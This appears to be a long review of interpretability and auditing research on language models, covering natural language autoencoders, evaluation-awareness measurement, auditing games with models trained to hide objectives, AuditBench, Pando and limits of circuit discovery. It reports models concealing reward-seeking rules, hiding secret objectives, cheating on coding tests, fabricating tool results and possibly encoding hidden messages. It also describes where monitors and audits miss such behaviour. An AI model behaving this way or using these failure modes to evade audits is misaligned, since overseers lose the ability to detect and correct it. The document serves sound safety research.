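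The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but there the researchers could use the layer where earlier work had located the plan. An NLA reads a single layer, and the plan in Opus 4.6 may act mainly in another.

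The edited explanation also contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a rule in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The explanations showed that the model had registered the rule. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model at one token, the closing bracket of the rule, it became much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. A random change of the same kind had less effect, and every answer was still a number.

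The edit supplied no odd number, so the model must have used the changed information to choose one. This is the better evidence that an explanation can capture something that affects a decision. But the behaviour is sensitive to the size of the reward and to details of how the model generates text, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### A hidden code between the two models

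The loss does not require the explanation to mean what it appears to mean. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries information. In early runs without the warm start, some explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by rewriting finished explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow during training. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences, or removing contradictions, made the reconstructions much worse, but those changes also remove content. They found little evidence of a code, though they think enough training would probably produce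 one.

These tests check for codes in the wording or layout, but the verbaliser could also encode information in its choice of false statements. If it consistently mentioned a cookery book when the text was about chemistry, the reconstructor could learn that the cookery book meant chemistry, and translating the description into French would not remove the signal.

### False statements about the text

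NLA explanations contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split the explanations for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and check each against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, in this check, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about people and other named things, and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were related to the subject. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention.

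The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers looked for repeated themes in the explanations and put little trust in single details.

Zhang and Turner tested how much the reconstruction score depends on the descriptions being true. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual summaries and one with summaries that Claude deliberately filled with false statements. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, even though 99.3% of the second's claims were false. Some of the information may have come from the last token of the text, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when told to make everything else up. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about that token explained 67%.

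Training does remove material that doesn't help reconstruction. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. A false statement that varies with the text can help distinguish activations, so it may survive training.

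Other researchers disagree with Anthropic about whether the problem stays constant during training. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). These models are much smaller than Opus 4.6, and the studies used different judges, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

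Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly rules out up and down. The remaining directions are opposites, so their average is still zero. A reconstructor that must give a single best guess does no better than before, and the verbaliser gets no reward for the information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove the noise. Ruling out up and down now helps. On Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8% and was about as useful on other tests.

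Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims directly. When they did this throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. When they did it for a short phase at the end, the explanations became more accurate and only slightly vaguer. They also found that training for longer can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks, even while its reconstructions improve.

### How many false alarms

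The dispute over false positives is about what these errors mean for an inspector. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of claims. Their check compares claims only with the text, so it could count a correct statement about the model's own inference as unsupported, but many of the claims are plainly invented.

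Yet tests for one particular finding have produced few false alarms. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. A judge then searched the explanations for signs that the model knew the result was invented. In transcripts without an invented result, the judge saw such signs only about 1% of the time.

Tests with secret words gave similar results. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs trained on four ordinary models to versions fine-tuned to conceal the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often a secret word appears when the model is hiding a different one. Its explanations describe the difference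 between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. Wrong secret words rarely appeared, except for common ones. "Book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for versions of Qwen2.5-7B that were hiding some other word, so its appearance would be very weak evidence that a model was hiding it.

The high rate of invented details is compatible with the low false-alarm rates because a verbaliser can invent most of its details and still almost never invent one specific, unusual theme. The low false-alarm rates therefore apply when an inspector has chosen in advance what to look for. If the inspector is reading explanations to discover an unknown objective, every invented detail is a possible false lead.

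### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Inspectors can decide in advance to look for evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, produced an explanation for each token, and had another model grade whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one explanation was graded positive. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

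That agreement shows that the grader reads explanations much as people do, but by itself it would not be good enough for this rule. If 3% of explanations from ordinary conversations were wrongly marked as aware, independently of one another, about 78% of those transcripts would contain at least one:

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78$$

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai, compared with 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. In the destructive-coding runs, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

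Because nobody can observe what the model believed in these cases, the researchers changed three things that should affect its belief and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

The first was the source of the transcripts. Among 50 from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. That 4% gives a rough noise level. The measure exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The measure also stayed low on real conversations flagged for harmful content, which resemble safety tests.

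They then steered the model with directions taken from prompts that did or did not state that it was being tested. Steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it in all six evaluations tested. They also made the prompts for eleven evaluations more realistic. For example, they turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance.

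The results are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't show how strongly a model believes it is in a test. The rule of one positive in 50 is arbitrary, and sampling can miss a brief thought. In a blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote that it suspected a test. Even explanations for tokens right next to such remarks did not mention the suspicion.

### Identifying without explaining

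The three changes also leave open what the NLA is detecting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) points out that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark would respond to the changes in the same way as a belief about being tested. The changes show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief.

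Šekrst and Geld's main argument is that the reconstruction score does not measure whether an explanation correctly describes what an activation does. Suppose the explanation of an activation is that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part describes what the activation does. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

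An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. They deleted single claims from explanations and found that removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than removing an unrelated false claim, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the subject. They tested only claims about the text, because nobody has correct answers to check claims about the model's reasoning against.

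As further evidence, Bazzani and Mossing cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, which tested whether NLAs and several other activation-based tools help predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits its prompt. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. An explanation that captured why the model acted as it did should have improved them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat explanations as hypotheses and check them with other methods. They don't claim that a good reconstruction proves an explanation true. The hypotheses can be useful: in one test, auditors found a planted objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, compared with less than 3% without the NLA. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and often unavailable for hidden objectives, where the tool is most needed.

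The experiment with rewards and penalties partly answers Šekrst and Geld, because it tested an explanation by its effect on the model's choices. They accept that the edited state influenced the choice. But the model might have responded just as it would to a new instruction in the prompt, which would not show that it had held a belief about rewards. For many safety purposes, the effect on behaviour matters more than whether the state counts as a belief. If removing a state makes a model more likely to attempt blackmail, evaluators need to know about it.

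The description matters more for an internal objective. "The model is trying to make the user depend on it" and "the model has noticed that the user may come to depend on it" share most of their words and might produce nearly the same reconstructed activation. Šekrst and Geld propose editing the part of the explanation that describes a state's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part, and inspectors should mark it as unverified. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. In the contract example, they would change "increase the user's dependence" to "reduce it" and see whether the model drafts different clauses.

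## Tests on models given a hidden objective on purpose

Nobody knows the true goals of an ordinary model, so an inspector who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is harmless or the tools failed to detect a problem. Researchers avoid this difficulty by training a hidden objective into a model. They give the model to auditors who don't know the objective, and record how many find it and which tools they use. They call the exercise an auditing game and refer to the models as "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other species.

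### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target model's objective is to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models have flaws, and a language model that learned about these flaws could earn high scores with bad answers.

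Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from synthetic documents about a fictional research paper attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are innocuous, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others are harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

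The resulting objective affects the model's behaviour across domains. The model adds chocolate to recipes, recommends bottled water, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. Someone who reviewed only its recipes or only its code would see a minor quirk. To win, an auditor must find the one motive behind all the quirks. An inspector would face the same task with a model that encouraged dependence in software, hiring and contracts.

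*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model and three found the objective. Their methods included behavioural tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders. Success depended heavily on access to the training data. Anthropic explains that the successful interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the data behind it. This may not be possible for an objective that arises by accident, because the training data may contain no document that describes it.

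A follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times. The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, including the fake documents, but failed when the autoencoder's training data excluded those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text.

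### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only, and gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. The agent had no access to the target's training data, and it won if its report established that the target knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. As mentioned earlier, it won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

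In a typical successful attempt, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and read the NLA's explanations across the whole answer. Some of these explanations described the habit as one of the "known reward model biases". The NLA helped agents connect a habit they had already found to the motive, which is the hard step when an objective spans several fields, but it did not help them find many more habits.

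Some of what the NLA wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation, because it started as a copy of the target and its weights already held the content of the fake paper. The result also depended on the layer used. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but never the reward models behind them.

An unsuccessful audit at this success rate is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an objective, that an audit would find it 15% of the time, and that audits never raise false alarms. After one audit that finds nothing, the probability is still almost 9%:

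$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 0.086$$

Searching the training data worked well when the agent looked in the right place. Agents that had only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost at once. Agents that had all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from later training stages and mostly searched there.

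The Jacobian lens also detected traces of the motive. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words as the target began to answer requests for a banana bread recipe, a description of itself, or the product of 17 and 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective, and the older logit lens showed neither in the target.

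An auditor looking for a cross-domain objective would want a signal like this, which appears whatever the task. But the researchers already knew the hidden objective and looked for those two words. Most of the other top words were ordinary, such as "chat" and "bot", and an auditor who saw "reward" among them would still have to guess what the model was doing about rewards.

The researchers also applied the lens to MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. One prompt asked for a program to check credit-card numbers. When they made the reply begin with "I", a normal model's list contained words such as "code" and "request", while the cheating model's contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The signal was absent on prompts unrelated to coding, which fits the model's good behaviour in chat.

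However, these words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Learning to cheat made them more common, and safety training then made them less common. They may therefore reflect both what the model had read and what it was disposed to do. They would be a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove an intention to deceive.

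### AuditBench

Testing one model with one objective can't establish which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models, in February 2026. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional model with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. One of the 14 is close to the example of dependence, because the model secretly steers conversations towards an emotional bond so that users become attached to it.

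For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had uncovered it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them to conceal it. The milder training used examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the harsher training also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

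The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and had at most one other tool in each test. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
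| A helper model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester of behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use the model's text rather than its internals. They work because a model that has learned to hide something in its answers may still reveal it in other kinds of text. One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated them. With this tool the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it,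 while none of the internal tools helped.

The internal tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder secrecy training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the harsher secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The hardest targets were models that had learned from conversations and had the harsher training. Agents succeeded on these 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

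A tool that produces useful evidence on its own may not help an agent that uses it. One target wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also neglected their tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, they never used it. Honesty steering misled agents because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated. Sheshadri and colleagues think such problems may shrink as agents become more capable.

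### When a model won't explain itself

An auditor has little need for tools that read activations if a model reveals its hidden objective in what it writes. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates what internal tools add from what an auditor could learn by asking the model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it using a rule that depends on only one to four of them.

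The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully after each decision, and another third to give a confident explanation that cited only facts the rule ignores. The rest were not trained to give explanations. GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a model's decisions, along with the output of one tool, and tried to infer the rule. GPT-4.1 used GPT-5.1's inferred rule to predict 90 further decisions.

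| Information in addition to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
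| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Training a model to report its own rule therefore gave the best result in the table when the reports were true, but false reports were slightly worse than no explanation. This limits self-report training as an auditing method, because an inspector doesn't know whether the reports are true. Zhong and colleagues could train models to report truthfully only because they already knew each rule. For an unknown objective, developers would have to hope that honesty learned on known cases carried over.

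The gradient methods were the only internal tools that helped consistently. They estimate how much the decision would change if each input changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refined version of them. The other tools mostly detected which facts were in the input, whether or not the rule used them. This is the familiar problem of finding information in the activations that doesn't drive the behaviour. The identity of the fact explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

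Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can add. Let A be the best accuracy anyone could reach from the observed decisions and the explanation, and A′ the best they could reach with the tool's output as well:

$$0 \le A' - A \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

Here, I is the information about the model's next decision that the tool adds to what the auditor already has, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If a model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. When an internal tool finds a planted objective, its success may therefore depend on the model being one that would have given the same information to anyone who asked.

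### A hidden aim in ordinary answers

Auditors may also be able to detect an aim in answers that look innocent. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) used a system prompt to tell Olmo 3 7B that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and that it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave short answers to everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do about receiving too much change. Amram discarded any answer that looked suspicious.

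The pretrained version of the model then scored each remaining answer x under two descriptions of its author:

$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{secretly harmful assistant}) - \log P(x \mid \text{ordinary assistant})$$

One answer carries little information, so Amram added up the scores of 30. A set of 30 answers from the secretly harmful model would have a higher total than a set from the same model without the prompt 94% of the time. When asked which model had written the answers, GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time and the model that had written them was right 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

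Adding up faint evidence in this way could help detect an objective that slightly biases every answer. However, the auditor has to describe the objective, and so must already suspect the right one. The objective here also came from a prompt, which the model obeyed by behaving well. An objective learned in training might affect the model's wording less, or differently.

### Comparison with reference models

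An auditor with no particular suspicion can look for ways in which a model differs from others. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train a sparse dictionary of features on the activations of four reference models at once. For a new model, they fit a table D that rebuilds its activations h as well as possible from the shared features z. What remains is

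$$r = h - Dz$$

They then train a second sparse autoencoder on this remainder r. Its features should describe what the new model does that the reference models don't.

To test the method, Wu and Che planted the same three objectives in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The method ranked a feature for the planted objective first in all six test runs. On Mistral, an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked its best matching feature 12th, and a dictionary shared between only two models ranked its best match 9th. They did not run these two comparisons on Qwen.

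The researchers also suppressed the six highest-ranked directions while the models wrote their answers. The share of answers that expressed the planted objective fell from 1.000 to 0.000, on average across all objectives and both models. So the directions control the behaviour, which their high rank alone would not have shown.

The perfect score is weaker evidence that the method can discover a hidden objective. Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with matched ones that did not, so they already knew when the model was misbehaving. The rate on the matched prompts was zero before suppression and stayed there, which is little evidence that the answers remained good. Wu and Che warn that suppression can make answers generic, and they present it as a diagnostic test rather than a finished remedy.

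The method also treats anything all the reference models share as normal. If developers had trained them all on similar user ratings, and they had all learned to encourage dependence, the remainder would contain no sign of it.

Comparison can also reveal features that nobody planted. In the unmodified Qwen model, the remainder contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing them reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, it reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. It barely changed responses to a hundred prompts on subjects such as cooking and mathematics. Wu and Che note that all four reference models had Western training, and that the same features might have looked ordinary in a comparison with models trained more like Qwen.

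### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

Researchers plant most hidden objectives through narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples that all concern one behaviour. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that this leaves unusually clear traces. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, then amplified this difference while the model generated text. This often revealed the planted behaviour. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data made the traces harder to read.

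In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how far scores depend on the training by planting the same quirks in different ways. The three quirks were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers made 61 small models using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might have been easier to find in some models simply because it appeared more often.

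Six of the methods added the quirk to a finished model. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, altered some of the examples that Olmo's developers had used in the model's original post-training, so the model learned the quirk along with its other habits. Models made this way were often harder to interpret. The researchers also trained 96 more models to imitate the answers of models with a quirk, starting each from a different base model than its teacher's. These were generally much harder still to interpret.

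Apart from this, no method of planting an objective made it consistently easy or hard to detect across quirks, tools and base models. A score such as 58% on AuditBench or first place in the Wu and Che test therefore depends on how the researchers planted the objective as well as on the quality of the tool. The AuditBench results had already suggested this, since the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers trained the target models.

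Planting an objective can also damage a model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanation. Their ordinary conversation scored 86% as high as the original model's for quality, but their written reasoning scored only 47% as high for how natural it looked. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models to follow the same rules by a gentler method, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to each question, and most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. This damage may therefore explain part of the logit lens's poor score on Pando.

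A damaged model's objective isn't always harder to find. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of these models. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge. But for a bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, and other differences between the models could explain them.

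Researchers also disagree about how to make planted objectives more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated chat into the training. Wang and colleagues found that this made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons they ran, and that their unmixed medical models had left hardly any readable traces anyway. They prefer to blend the trained weights with the original ones:

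$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one model biased by patients' age, setting q to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before and made the model more like the original in other respects. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to study.

### The case for planting objectives anyway

Zhong and colleagues argue that an artificial test can still show the minimum difficulty of the real task. If a tool can't recover a short rule about ten labelled facts, it is unlikely to find a subtle objective in a deployed model. This argument assumes that planted objectives are easier to find than natural ones. Narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces, which supports the assumption, but the damaged Pando models weaken it. A failure on a planted objective proves that a tool can miss one, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the tool would miss a real one.

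The main alternative to planting objectives is to study faults that arise by accident and that researchers later confirm by other means, such as the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. These cases are as realistic as possible, but researchers know about them only because someone noticed and explained the fault. A collection of them leaves out any objective that every tool missed, so researchers can't use it to calculate how often tools miss hidden objectives. They can calculate this with planted objectives because they know how many there are to find.

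Sheshadri et al. recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which of these models future ones will resemble. Szablewski et al. and Wang et al. have published their models, so anyone can test a new tool on the same quirk planted by several methods.

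## Limits that apply to every inspection method

Better tools could help auditors find planted objectives more often, but some difficulties would affect any tool because they come from how networks compute or from how few inputs anyone can inspect. Some of these limits have mathematical proofs, others have been measured in experiments, and a few are still conjectures.

### Several explanations can fit the same network

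To explain a behaviour, researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce it, and then work out which algorithm the circuit runs. Each step can have several acceptable answers. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 might check whether at least one input is 1 and then exclude the case in which both are. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true. The two algorithms agree on all four possible inputs, so researchers could distinguish them only by examining the network's internals.

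In 2025 Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network's internals determine a single explanation of how it works, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that several circuits, several interpretations, and several ways of matching an algorithm to the network's parts could all pass the field's usual tests at once. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers kept only the smallest faithful ones, and networks with random weights also had explanations that fitted.

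*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same ambiguity in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers looked for a set of connections that could do this with all the others set to zero. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each ranked the right name higher every time. They also found a working set of just three connections, and could still find another good set after removing any one of the three.

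Such sets of connections show what parts of a network can do alone, which may differ from what they do in the full model. Removing the first set leaves 93% of the second set's connections in place, but the remaining network preferred the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. So to work, the second set must need either the 96 connections it shares with the first set or the removal of most connections outside it.

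Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, left the rest of the network running. The questions needed two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model answers the first step alone. In three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer.

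It hardly matters which circuit an inspector finds if different parts of a model do the same computation, but they do not always do so. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised, but those from one group of tokens generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect a difference, since they found one in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst has to make and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

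Another reply is that better experiments can rule explanations out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A alone reproduces the network's normal behaviour, and so does B alone. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Forcing one part to 1 while the input is 0 does:

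| | Normal output | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation: A alone | X | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation: B alone | X | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation: A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation matches the network in every column. If one of the candidate explanations is exactly right, further experiments can eliminate only the wrong ones. But the researcher has to know which experiments to run. In a large network, a second pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the experiments that would reveal it.

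The choice of experiment can also mislead. In another test by Yavuz, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had no effect. The 12 neurons therefore seemed to hold knowledge about capitals. But replacing their values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

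Practical criteria also help, because an inspector may only need an explanation that suits a particular purpose. Either copy is enough to predict the output of the network with two copies, but disabling the computation requires knowing about both, because removing A leaves B working. The same would apply to a model with two pathways that favour making users dependent.

Measurements on the small networks show that explanations can be ambiguous, and for the network with two copies this has been proved. Chen and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions about superposition, that a large model should have many faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows very rapidly with a model's width and depth, so scale probably makes the problem worse. However, Yavuz found a hint that explanations are less ambiguous when the model is more confident of its answer. Separate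 sufficient subsets existed in 4 of the 13 more confident cases, compared with 13 of the 15 less confident ones. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data, so this result needs to be tested on new data.

### The cost of finding an explanation

Trying all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons is easy. With 60 neurons there are about 10¹⁸ subsets, and a computer that checked a billion of them each second would need more than 36 years. A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but complexity theory can show when such a method is unlikely to exist.

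In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied computational complexity theory to multilayer perceptrons. They proved that it is NP-complete to find a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, then for any method of solving this problem there are networks on which the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

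Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still. An inspector can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input means searching for one where the circuit and the network differ. A network that takes 100 on-off values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Accepting a slightly larger circuit does not remove the difficulty, because no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and for finding neurons that every working circuit needs. Inspectors would like to find neurons that every working circuit needs because disabling them would stop the behaviour whichever pathway produced it.

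More modest questions are easy to answer. An inspector who wants to find a working circuit and one neuron essential to it, and who accepts some unnecessary neurons, can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron removed is the essential one, and the circuit consists of that neuron and those that remain. For 60 neurons, this takes at most 60 checks. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automated method that removes one component at a time does roughly this. That would explain why the method often finds something useful, and why its circuits contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

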